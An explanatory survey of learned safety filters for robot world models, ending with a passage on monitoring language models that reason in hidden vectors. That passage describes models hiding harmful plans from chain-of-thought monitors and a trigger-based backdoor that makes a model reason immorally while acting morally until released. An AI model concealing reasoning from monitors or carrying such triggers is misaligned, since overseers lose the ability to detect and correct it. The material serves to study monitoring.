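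The finished system is a safety filter, a monitor that replaces a robot's proposed action when that action would lead to failure. Fifteen times a second, the world model predicts the latent state that the proposed action would produce. If V for that state is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, it carries out the safety network's action. The threshold should be zero in theory, but the team set it at 0.3 for the sweets to allow for errors.

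### Results for a car, some blocks and a bag of sweets

The simulated car provides the most exact test, because it has only three variables and a computer can calculate the true V on a grid. The car drives at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. Using camera images, the filter classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 of 0.984. A similar filter given the car's exact position and the equations of motion scored 0.987.

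Both scores treat safe states as the positive class. If unsafe states are the positive class instead, which is more usual for a monitor, the image-based filter has an F1 of 0.948, calculated from the paper's figures. It recognised 98.6% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe ones. The safety network also steered the car to safety from 240 of 250 starting points where escape was possible.

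In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks as long as they didn't fall over. In one unsafe run, the failure classifier reacted only at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter raised the success rate from 64% to 80% and lowered the share of runs with a fallen red block from 36% to 20%.

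An alternative filter, which estimated the risk of failure instead of checking whether the robot could still avoid it, was much more sensitive to its threshold. At one setting, blocks fell in 28% of runs. A stricter setting reduced this to 22%, but the robot failed to finish the task in 70% of runs.

For the real bag of sweets, the team deliberately trained a bad policy. In its demonstrations, a person lifted the bag by the closed end, with the opening secretly sealed so that nothing fell out. With an unsealed bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and four of 15 with it. Only one sweet fell out in three of those four. The sample is small, but if the filter had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur only about 3% of the time.

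The filter also did not disrupt safe behaviour. A well-trained policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs, with or without the filter. When a person controlled the arm, the filter stopped a sharp upward pull on the closed end and slowed sideways movements, but it did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

No spills occurred when the bag was a different colour or the table was covered with a black cloth. But the filter failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and more papery. With one of them, it began to intervene before the spill but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old one, but the transition network had never learned how a stiffer bag moves.

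The system as a whole has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and V can each be wrong. The latent state may also omit something important, and *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows that this can force a filter to refuse safe actions along with unsafe ones.

### AnySafe: defining failure with a picture

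The filter for the sweets can prevent only the kind of failure labeled in its training images. To protect a different object, someone would have to label new images, train a new classifier and learn V again. AnySafe needs only a new picture of the result to avoid, such as chocolates in one corner of a table. Unlike TikTok's retrieval system, AnySafe has to prevent a match.

AnySafe uses the negative of the cosine similarity to the picture as the margin. For the robot, Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector, the network that picks out failure-related features before the comparison, on 300 recordings labeled by where the objects were in each image. As a result, two images count as similar when their objects are in nearly the same place. A picture of a cracked cup would not teach the robot to avoid cracking cups, because the labels did not cover damage.

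To train V, the team repeatedly picked a random image from the world model's recordings and treated it as the outcome to avoid, so they didn't need a list of forbidden outcomes. V takes the current latent state and the latent state of the chosen image as inputs, so one network covers many constraints.

In the robot test, a person controlled an arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush. The team recorded 30 sweeps towards a forbidden area and replayed them with the AnySafe filter on. The chocolates appear to have come too close to the area in fewer than 2% of recorded states. AnySafe also succeeded more often than three older filters, each trained for one fixed region of the table. When the picture showed a forbidden area between two of those regions, AnySafe detected the danger that all three fixed filters missed.

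Users can also choose how cautious the filter is. When the team lowered the accepted miss rate from 10% to 1% and replayed 15 sweeps at each setting, the robot kept the chocolates further from the forbidden area. This required no retraining, because subtracting a constant from every margin in the equation subtracts the same constant from every V.

However, the statistical guarantee behind this setting covers only the similarity measure. Conformal calibration limits how often a state that matches the picture scores too low on similarity to count as a failure. The robot instead acts on V, a learned estimate of how similar the situation will become. Agrawal and colleagues apply the calibrated threshold to V on the assumption that its errors are small.

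Their car simulation suggests that this assumption can lead the filter to miss dangers. They calibrated the similarity measure for a miss rate of 0.5%, yet V accepted 8.2% of unsafe states as safe. (The paper calls this the false positive rate, apparently because it counts safe states as positive.) The two rates cover different states, since the first covers only situations that already match the picture and the second also includes those that can no longer avoid a match. But a user who sets a 0.5% miss rate can't expect the filter to miss only 0.5% of dangers. Without the projector, V accepted 48% of unsafe states.

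Calibrating V directly would require examples labelled by whether the robot could still have avoided the failure. A simulator can check this by trying other actions from the same state. On a real table, the sweep happens only once, so nobody can be certain what a different movement would have done.

### Correcting an action instead of taking over

The filters for the sweets and the chocolates leave the policy in full control until the last moment, then replace its action entirely. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) calls this kind of intervention abrupt and contrasts it with filters that gently steer the policy as it approaches the danger. An abrupt filter can keep a robot safe but stop it from finishing its task. For example, if the policy keeps trying to lift the bag of sweets by the wrong end and the filter keeps pushing the arm back down, the robot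 never gets the bag off the table.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, developed a smoother method called LatentCBF. A control barrier function limits how quickly a robot may use up its safety margin. In LatentCBF, a network Q estimates the safety value that would follow from each action, and an action is acceptable if

Q(action) − ε ≥ α × (Q(safest action) − ε)

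Here ε is a small allowance for errors, and α, which is between 0 and 1, sets how strict the filter is. Suppose the safest action scores 0.65, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.85. The filter then accepts any action that scores at least 0.05 + 0.85 × (0.65 − 0.05) = 0.56, and picks the one closest to the policy's own choice. The robot might slide the bag along the table as planned but leave out the upward part of the movement.

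This method needs a V that changes gradually, and the original filter did not provide one. Its classifier was trained on yes-or-no labels, so the margin stayed high for almost every safe image and then dropped suddenly, which made most actions look equally safe until the last moment. The team added a training penalty that uses the same labels but makes the margin change steadily between safe and failed latent states. In a car simulation, this reduced the largest jump in the margin between steps by 86%.

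A second problem was that the original filter learned V mostly from imagined runs that followed its own cautious safety network, which might never pick up the bag. It therefore had little practice judging the actions a working policy would propose. For LatentCBF, half of the imagined runs followed the task policy instead.

In the car simulation, the smoother filter's corrections were on average 45% smaller than those of a switching filter with the same safety value. Neither filter allowed a collision in 100 runs, while the unfiltered policy avoided collisions in only 41% of runs. The next table gives the results for a real robot arm and a bag of sweets, averaged over three starting positions with 20 runs each.

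| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without a spill | Lifted the bag safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the smoother margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Full LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter turned every spill into a stall, so it did not increase the number of completed tasks. LatentCBF guided most of those runs to a safer grasp. In one starting position the policy never spilled even without a filter, so only the other 40 runs tested prevention. Zero spills in 40 runs is compatible with a true spill rate of about 7%.

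All the stalls with LatentCBF came from the starting position where the policy sometimes chose a safe grasp and sometimes an unsafe one. The filter occasionally pushed the arm into positions unlike those in the policy's training data, and the policy then couldn't continue. To finish the task safely, the policy has to be able to continue from wherever the filter moves the arm.

### Constraints given in words

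Some instructions are easier to give in words than in pictures. A parent may want to tell a robot to avoid the wine bottle without first photographing a collision with it. One approach translates the instruction into geometry. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes a system for mobile robots in which a language model fills in constraint templates, a vision system finds the named objects in three dimensions, and a conventional safety filter keeps the robot away from them.

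In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) made the safety value depend on a language instruction. They used the vision-language part of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model to combine camera images, the arm's position and a sentence such as "avoid the milk box" into one vector. They then trained a single network to estimate the safety value from that vector and a proposed action, so the same scene can get different values under different instructions.

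Training still requires a way to detect when a constraint has been broken. The team tested whether vision-language models could do this by giving 11 of them 250 images of failures and 250 of safe moments. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 had the highest overall accuracy, at 75.8%, but caught only 56.4% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% but wrongly flagged 64.4% of the safe images. Four models classified every safe image correctly but caught none or almost none of the failures.

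Tabbara and colleagues judged these labels too unreliable and used exact distances from the simulator instead. Newer models may produce more reliable labels. The filter accepts constraints in words, but it learned what counts as a violation from measurements, so it has not yet been tested on harms that are hard to measure, such as spills.

The table shows results from 50 simulated scenes per task. The unfiltered robot ignored the constraint, and in the stacking tasks the team arranged the blocks so that it would always reach for the wrong one first.

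| Task and constraint | Obeyed the constraint, without → with filter | Task success, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Move a block, avoid named objects | 24% → 54% | 100% → 40% |
| Wipe a table, avoid named objects | 16% → 28% | 62% → 6% |
| Stack three blocks in a given order | 0% → 80% | 0% → 52% |
| Stack four blocks in a given order | 0% → 64% | 0% → 0% |

The filter was much better at choosing blocks than at preventing collisions. Part of the difficulty is that an arm and a bottle can overlap in a camera image without touching. When the filter received exact object positions instead of images, collisions in the wiping task fell from 72% to 48%.

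The team made the robot approach both a named object and an unnamed one to check whether the filter responded to the words or avoided everything. In the block-moving task, the robot hit the named object in 26% of runs and touched the unnamed one in 74%. With objects missing from the filter's training, the figures were 52% and 60%, a difference that could be chance with 50 scenes. The filter worked better with new block colours, selecting the right block in 82% of three-block runs.

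The main version of the method is also too slow for the robot, which needs a new command every 50 milliseconds, because comparing 200 possible corrections takes about 220 milliseconds. Using the safety network's first suggestion takes only 43 milliseconds, but this made three-block stacking succeed less often.

### Growing more cautious when predictions prove wrong

The M&M's experiment shows what can happen when an object moves in a way unfamiliar to the world model. Earlier filters tried to detect such cases by comparing predictions from several networks and treating disagreement as a warning. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how this can fail. They trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' predictions still matched, but they were all wrong, and the car crashed.

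At every step, Cao and Bansal's filter compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new camera images. The distance between the two vectors is the prediction error. The filter uses recent errors to define a region around the world model's next prediction and searches that region for the latent state with the lowest V. It then decides as if that worst-case state were the true one.

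The size of the region adapts as the robot moves. With the settings used on the real robot, the region normally covers about 80% of the errors seen so far. This target rises to 84% after an error too large for the region and falls to 79% after a smaller one. A fixed upper limit on the region's size, set from earlier recordings, prevents the filter from searching latent states that are too far from anything real.

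In the slippery area, the car moved further than predicted, the region grew, and the filter steered away from the obstacle in time. In another test, a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed 20 recorded failures and 20 successes under three conditions with four filters, making 480 runs in total.

All four filters prevented many failures under familiar conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the original latent safety filter and one adaptive filter prevented few failures, while Cao and Bansal's filter and the one based on disagreement still prevented many. The filters differed most when the camera images arrived ten steps late (about two-thirds of a second). In that test, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many runs as the next best.

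A separate simulation tested whether the robot could still finish its task after an intervention, which replays can't show. An arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When the team disturbed the world model's timing, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures but often stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate, although it also left more tasks unfinished than under normal conditions.

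The paper's statistical guarantee is loose and covers prediction errors, not accidents. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% chance that errors fall outside the region in at most 45% of steps, plus an allowance that shrinks over time but is still 11 percentage points after ten seconds. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's own interventions can make them different. The method also can't respond to an unfamiliar object until at least one prediction about it has failed.

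### Recognising danger without knowing which action is safe

A safety filter has to detect danger and choose what the robot does next. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested these abilities separately and found a large gap between them.

Bolla first used the best possible world model, an exact copy of the simulator the robot was working in. Before each movement, the filter ran the policy's planned actions in the copy. If they broke a safety rule, for example by pushing another object more than 5 millimetres, the filter tried 15 alternative plans from the same policy and chose the one with the fewest violations. If every plan was unsafe, it also tried lifting the arm out of the way. On one set of ten tasks, this raised the share of safe runs with π0.5 from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task completion fell from 88% to 83%.

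Bolla then trained networks to predict whether a plan would break a rule. They detected dangerous situations well, with an AUROC of up to 0.864, but a network that never received the plan reached the same score. The score is therefore little evidence that the networks predicted the effects of the robot's actions. If a cup is at the edge of a table, almost any movement nearby looks risky, and a detector can recognise this without predicting which movement would save the cup. When the networks ranked 16 plans for the same situation, their average AUROC was between 0.551 and 0.560, barely better than guessing. Several learned world models did no better.

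These networks had little chance to learn the difference, because only 1,641 of the 46,202 decisions in their training data offered both safe and unsafe plans. They also weren't trained with the reachability equation, and the experiments with sweets show that a learned V can choose good corrections in at least one narrow task. Still, Bolla's result is a reason to distrust any filter supported only by a high AUROC over many different situations. The more relevant test is whether the filter can rank actions within one situation.

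Even the exact simulator lost much of its advantage when it started from slightly wrong positions. A typical error of 3.2 millimetres removed 70% of the safety improvement on one set of tasks and 34% on another. Real position trackers did worse than expected from their typical error, because a few large errors mattered more than many small ones.

In more than 40% of cases where π0.5's first plan was unsafe, none of 64 alternatives from the same policy was safe either. Trying one or two simple retreats whenever the first plan looked unsafe, without ranking any other plans, was almost as safe as using the full filter. The full filter was also far too slow for a real robot. It took 5 to 8 seconds to replace an unsafe plan, but the next decision was due in a quarter of a second.

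## Harm that the sensors or the encoder do not capture

Even a filter that ranks actions perfectly can miss a hazard that its input doesn't capture. A cup of hot water can look exactly like a cup of cold water. If the camera images match, a world model gives both cups the same latent state, and the filter gives both the same safety value. The same limit applies to every detector that reads an embedding, including TikTok's video retrieval and the probes on a robot's activations.

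### One vector, one decision

Write *x* for the true situation, *g*(*x*) for what the sensors record, and *E*(*g*(*x*)) for the vector that the encoder makes from the recording. For a proposed action *u*, a filter's decision is

decision = *r*(*E*(*g*(*x*)), *u*)

If a safe situation and an unsafe one produce the same vector, *r* must return the same output for both, so it either misses the danger or raises a false alarm. More training, a larger classifier or a new threshold can't prevent both errors.

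Mootz and colleagues distinguish two ways that harm can go uncaptured. If a harmful and a harmless situation produce identical recordings, any encoder will give both the same vector, so the robot needs another sensor or another way to get the information. If the recordings differ but the vectors don't, the encoder has discarded the difference, and a better encoder could capture it from the same recordings.

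*HEARTH* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of missing sensor data. In the simulation, a robot arm had to pick up either the hot cup or the room-temperature one when both had the same colour, shape and weight. A similar task used iced and room-temperature cans. With colour cameras alone, the robot succeeded in 35% of 40 runs. Adding thermal images raised this to 75%, and in every failed run the team inspected, the robot had picked the right object but run out of time.

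### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested how missing information affects safety filters on a real robot arm. In one experiment, the arm holds a pan of wax on a hotplate, and an average temperature above 72°C counts as harm. They recorded 180 lifts with a colour camera and an infrared camera, and software labelled each moment from the infrared image. They then trained one filter on colour video alone and another on both colour and infrared video.

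In the test, the robot's ordinary policy left the pan where it was, so the wax would overheat unless the filter intervened. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but the colour-only filter lifted it in only 3 of 20. Kim and colleagues use the term "estimation gap" for this problem, where the current observations don't show whether the situation is already unsafe.

In a simulation in the same paper, a vehicle heated up inside a hot area and cooled down outside it, but colour images showed the burn only after it left. The filter with infrared images drove the vehicle out before it overheated. The colour-only filter had been trained on images that showed damage only after an exit, so it stopped the vehicle inside the hot area, where the vehicle overheated but no image showed the damage.

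The other real experiment involves a prediction gap, in which a camera can record the failure but gives too little warning beforehand. The robot tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. A spill means more than five visible grains outside the bottle. One world model used colour video, and another also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger.

The team ran 50 pours from a full bottle with the filter switched off. The video-only model estimated the probability of a spill at below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. The model with touch did so only once. The lack of touch data alone doesn't explain such low estimates, because half of the training recordings used an empty bottle, and an ideal video-only model would probably give a steep tilt about a 50% chance of causing a spill.

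### Measuring what an observation reveals

Kim and colleagues propose a test that developers can run before they deploy a filter. It measures the mutual information between an observation *X* and the safety label *Y*, which is how much the observation reduces uncertainty about the label:

*I*(*Y*; *X*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about whether a case is safe before seeing the observation *X*. If a share *p* of cases is unsafe, *H*(*Y*) is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, which is 0 if every case has the same label and 1 if half of the cases are unsafe. *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation. The score is the reduction in uncertainty, *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*), divided by *H*(*Y*). It is 0 if the observation gives no information about safety and 1 if it fully determines the label.

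Nobody can calculate *H*(*Y* | *X*) exactly for camera images, so the team replaced it with the average prediction loss of a linear probe trained to estimate the probability of harm from the encoder's embeddings. No probe can do better on average than the true probabilities, so the resulting estimate of the information is a lower bound.

Plain accuracy can hide a gap. Suppose 20 of 100 images are unsafe, and a probe sorts the images into two groups.

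| Probe's estimate of the risk | Unsafe images | Safe images |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 2 |
| 13% | 12 | 78 |

If the probe labels the top group unsafe and the bottom group safe, it gets 86 images right, compared with 80 if it labelled every image safe. The uncertainty falls only from 0.72 bits to 0.58, which gives a score of 0.19. The real results for wax follow the same pattern.

| Input | Information score | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
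|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour video | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Rice, colour video | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |

Colour video reached an accuracy of 0.870, against 0.969 for infrared, but its information score was only 0.221, against 0.801, which means that video left most of the uncertainty in place. Kim and colleagues argue that their score separates the two inputs more sharply than accuracy or balanced accuracy does. But balanced accuracy shows the difference just as clearly when it is rescaled so that guessing scores 0 instead of 0.5, which gives 0.25 for video and 0.97 for infrared.

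The wax scores also come from a small sample, because the team divided 40 recordings among training, calibrating and testing the probe. A low score could mean that the camera never recorded the information, that the encoder dropped it, or that a linear probe is too simple to find it.

Colour video scores 0.962 in the rice task because it shows spilled rice clearly, so this test can't detect a prediction gap. To look for one, the team gave each world model three time steps of a recording, had it predict the next 16, and compared the predicted safety with the real outcome. The models with and without touch had almost the same overall F1 (0.991 and 0.988) because many of the cases were easy, but when they disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75% of the time.

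### Training with a sensor that is absent in use

An infrared camera on every robot would solve the wax problem. Kim and colleagues also tried using infrared only during training. They trained another world model, their third, to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images from colour video alone. With this model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

This training could not add temperature information to the colour images, and the encoder's information score was still only 0.15. It probably helped by linking the lifting movement to cooler wax, so the filter learned the right response but had little evidence about when to use it. The filter intervened at about 67°C on average, compared with 71°C for the filter that had infrared during operation, and its intervention temperature varied almost three times as much. These temperatures are converted from the paper's brightness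 values. Lifting the pan too early keeps the wax from overheating, but the wax may never melt.

Training with a sensor that will later be missing can teach a model to detect a cue only if the remaining sensors record some trace of it. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained policies without touch sensors to imitate policies that had them. Average success on four real tasks rose from 50% to 72.5%. But in a simulated task called Insert Hole, a touch sensor raised success from 25% to 85%, while the imitating policy stayed at 25%. In another simulated task, Grasp Classify, success was 48% with vision alone, 99% with touch and 51% after the imitation training. Yang and colleagues could not tell whether the images lacked the necessary information or the training failed to teach the policies to use it.

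For the rice, Kim and colleagues left the world models unchanged and used conformal calibration to set the alarm threshold from the 50 recorded spills. With an accepted miss rate of 12%, the video-only filter had to stop any pour with a predicted risk of 0.02 or more, while the filter with touch only had to stop pours at 0.24 or more. The table shows the share of pours that each filter allowed in 50 new runs per setting.

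| Filter | Full bottle | Empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour video | 14% | 18% |
| Colour video and touch | 14% | 60% |

Both filters let through the same share of spills, but the video-only filter stopped 82% of the harmless pours because it could barely distinguish an empty bottle from a full one.

A robot can sometimes act to get the missing information. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) studies robots that must reduce their uncertainty before they can be confident of staying safe. A robot with a force sensor might weigh the bottle before tilting it. This works only if the designer knows which quantity is missing. A learned latent state may not represent a quantity that never appeared in its training observations, in which case the robot's uncertainty estimate won't include it either.

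### Information that the encoder throws away

An encoder can also lose information about a danger that the camera recorded. Many world models learn by predicting their own next latent state, and the encoder can make that easier by discarding information. Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that this training can reach its best possible score while the encoder discards every unstable part of a system, meaning every part in which a small disturbance keeps growing. For example, an encoder that keeps a part that settles down by itself and drops one that runs out of control can still allow perfect predictions of its own next latent state.

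Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Towards Safe World Models* that a latent state may contain enough information for a task but not enough for safety. Prediction errors won't necessarily reveal the difference. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) simulated a cart that balances a pole on a track, with an encoder that keeps only the pole's angle and speed of rotation. The pole moved identically in two runs, so the encoder's vectors and the commands matched throughout. But the carts started at different positions and speeds, and ran off opposite ends of the track after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

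A monitor that reads only the vectors and commands could not have distinguished these runs, even with a complete record of both. Cao and Bansal's filter becomes more cautious when predictions fail, but here it would have had no error to respond to. The problem is milder when the missing quantity stabilizes on its own, because a filter can then allow for it with a fixed safety margin.

Both papers change the training to make the encoder keep more information. Toso and colleagues add the task of reconstructing a robot's whole sequence of actions from the first and last latent states, which forces the encoder to keep whatever those actions can change. *Latent Safety Filters* trains the encoder to preserve the cart's position. On a safety scale from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at its ends, the median estimated variation among states with nearly the same vector fell from 0.80 to 0.03. The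 latent model's prediction error was slightly larger on average with these encoders, so it would have been a poor guide for choosing an encoder.

In audio models, the encoder may capture a cue that still does not affect the answer. Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, trained probes to recognise seven speaking styles, such as whispering and laughing, from the activations of four models. Probes on the upper layers of the audio encoders were right about 82% to 85% of the time. When the team asked three of the models to describe the speaker's tone, they gave the right style in only 19.7% to 53.7% of cases.

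Qwen2-Audio scored lowest, although probes could still identify the style about 80% of the time throughout its language model. A better microphone or encoder would do little to raise its score. A developer could instead attach the monitor's probe to a layer where the style is still easy to detect.

### The smallest share of safe actions a filter must refuse

Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe actions a filter must block to stop the hazardous ones when it relies on a given encoder. They use recorded actions, each labelled safe or hazardous according to what happened next. Two camera images almost never produce the same vector, so they group similar latent states and similar actions into cells and consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. Their measure, the overlap, is the fraction of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazardous action.

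Here is an invented record of 1,000 safe actions and 100 hazards.

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards | Decision if the filter may miss none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0 | Accept |
| B | 250 | 0 | Accept |
| C | 200 | 5 | Refuse |
| D | 100 | 15 | Refuse |
| E | 50 | 80 | Refuse |

To catch every recorded hazard, the filter has to refuse every action in cells C, D and E. These cells contain 350 of the 1,000 safe actions, so the overlap is 35%.

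The proof is the same calculation for any number of cells. Let cell *j* contain *a*ⱼ safe actions and *b*ⱼ hazards. A filter that misses no hazard must refuse every cell in which *b*ⱼ is at least 1, along with all the safe actions there. It therefore refuses at least this share of the safe actions:

overlap = (sum of *a*ⱼ over cells with a hazard) / (sum of *a*ⱼ over all cells)

A filter that refuses exactly those cells refuses exactly that share, so the overlap is the minimum.

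Accepting cell C would lower refusals to 15%, but the filter would miss five hazards. If a better encoder moved 190 of the safe actions in C into their own cell, the overlap would fall to 16% with no misses.

Just one hazard in cell A, or one wrong label, would raise the overlap from 35% to 75%. Overlap also depends on the size of the cells. For one encoder in the team's experiments, it was about 53% when the latent states were divided into 50 groups, 45% with 100 and 37% with 200. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing encoders on the same data than as an absolute figure.

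### Three ways to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal and a block sits in a random place. The ball's sensors give its position and speed, but only the camera shows the block. An action counts as a hazard if the ball hits the block or a wall while being pushed or while braking afterwards.

The simplest design trains a classifier on the latent states of a finished world model. A second adds the safety labels to the world model's training. A third trains a separate encoder on the labels without changing the world model. Conformal calibration set each filter's accepted miss rate to 2%. All figures in the table are percentages.

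| Measure | Classifier only | Labels in the world model | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97 | 94–96 | 44–46 |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2 | 31.8 | 16.1 |
| Goals reached | 39 | 32 | 72 |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all runs ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The filter with the separate encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%.

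To check whether the encoders kept information about the block, the team made 600 pairs of scenes in which only the block's position differed. The same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The classifier-only filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter with the separate encoder was right about both scenes in 86% of pairs.

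The block is visible in the images, so the world model's encoder must have dropped it. The world model was already trained with Toso and colleagues' extra task, but pushing the ball never moves the block, so the encoder could reconstruct the pushes largely without encoding the block. Adding safety labels to the world model's training changed little. That may depend on how heavily the labels are weighted, and the paper reports only one training run with one setting.

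Overlap correctly identified the best encoder in this experiment, but a trained filter can refuse a smaller share of safe actions than the overlap, because it can make different decisions within a cell. The classifier-only filter refused 30% of safe actions although its overlap was 96%, partly because it was allowed to miss some hazards. The experiment also covered only one maze. In the runs with the planner, the separate encoder used a different classifier from the one used to measure its refusal rate, so the gain in goals reached may not come entirely from the encoder.

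### Why calibration does not remove the limit

All three filters came close to the 2% target, including the one that ignored the block. A filter can meet such a target even with random scores, but a filter with a worse encoder usually has to refuse more safe actions to meet it, as the video-only filter did with the empty bottles.

The target is also an average over all hazards. If the block causes a tenth of them, missing 15.3% of those adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall miss rate. A developer who is especially worried about one kind of harm has to calibrate on that kind separately, and needs enough recorded examples to do so. No method can guarantee a chosen error rate for each input without stronger assumptions or unlimited data, as Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*.

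Labels also limit what a monitor can catch. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) built a warning system from recordings in which a person stopped any run that looked unsafe. The guarantee covers situations that this person would flag, with the same robot policy and similar conditions. If someone had labelled the wax from colour video, wax that overheated without visibly melting would have counted as safe, and the calibrated miss rate could have looked low despite the overheating.

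New kinds of harm cause a similar problem. Xie and colleagues study classifiers that return a set of possible labels, which should include the right one at a chosen rate. They prove that if the next case has a previously unseen label with probability *p*, a standard method includes the right label at most 1 − *p* of the time. In one of their examples, half of new cases have new labels, so a method set to a 90% rate includes the right label at most 50% of the time.

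Suppose a monitor misses 10% of familiar harms and all unfamiliar ones, which make up a fifth of the total. Its real miss rate is 0.8 × 10% + 20%, or 28%. In practice, the monitor may catch some unfamiliar harms because they resemble familiar ones, but calibration doesn't measure how many.

The Good–Turing estimate can give a rough idea of how common unfamiliar harms are. It divides the number of kinds of harm that have occurred exactly once by the total number of recorded harms. If 100 recorded harms include 12 that are the only example of their kind, the estimate is that about 12% of future harms will be of a new kind. This works only for harms that somebody recognises and records, so it leaves out a case where wax overheats and neither a sensor nor a person notices.

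## Monitoring language models that reason or communicate in vectors

If a language model plans to deceive its user but gives a harmless answer, its recorded answers contain no sign of the plan. Models that reason in writing often leave signs of such plans in the text they produce before answering, which a monitor can check. When a model reasons in continuous thoughts, which it passes to itself as vectors, the monitor has no such text to check.

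### What a monitor gains from written reasoning

Most leading language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through this text, although people may not always be able to understand it. Nearly all of these models are transformers, in which information about each token moves up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top layers can return to the bottom for more processing only if the model writes a token and takes it in as its next input.

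Models also tend to write down plans even when they don't need to. Some have written "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring only its actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

A model that reasons in text can still do a short piece of harmful reasoning within its layers and write only harmless steps, so harmless text is weak evidence of safety on tasks that need little reasoning.

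### How a vector takes the place of a word

A model that reasons in writing produces each token in four steps:

1. Its layers turn the text so far into a vector *h*.
2. It multiplies *h* by a large matrix, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary.
3. It picks one token, such as "12".
4. It looks up the embedding of that token and uses it as the next input.

A continuous-thought model skips the second and third steps. It uses the vector itself as the next input, sometimes after a small learned transformation *g*:

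next input = *g*(*h*)

After a fixed number of these steps, the model goes back to writing words. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes the two best-known models, Coconut and CODI, this way.

Vectors are attractive because they can carry much more information than words. A token picked from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). A vector of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each takes 131,072 bits to store, though a model probably uses only a small part of that capacity. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) points out that picking a token discards the alternatives and their probabilities.

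Coconut trains a language model in stages to reason in vectors instead of words. The model first trains on written reasoning. Vectors then replace the first written step, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remain. The training loss covers only the remaining text and the answer, so nobody specifies what a vector should mean.

### Labelling a thought by what it would lead to

To train a probe that detects harmful thoughts, developers need labelled examples. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) adds a signal to the prompt and labels examples by whether the model then does something harmful. This method doesn't require interpreting the model's vectors.

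The experiment uses 12,000 short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral action. For each scenario, GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning. Ramjee then trained a small Coconut-style model to respond to two special tokens, an arming trigger and a release trigger. The arming trigger alone makes the model reason immorally but act morally. Adding the release trigger makes it act immorally too. The release trigger alone has no effect. The last column shows how the trained model behaved on 1,000 new scenarios.

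| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Action in training | Moral actions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | Moral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | Immoral | 12.4% |

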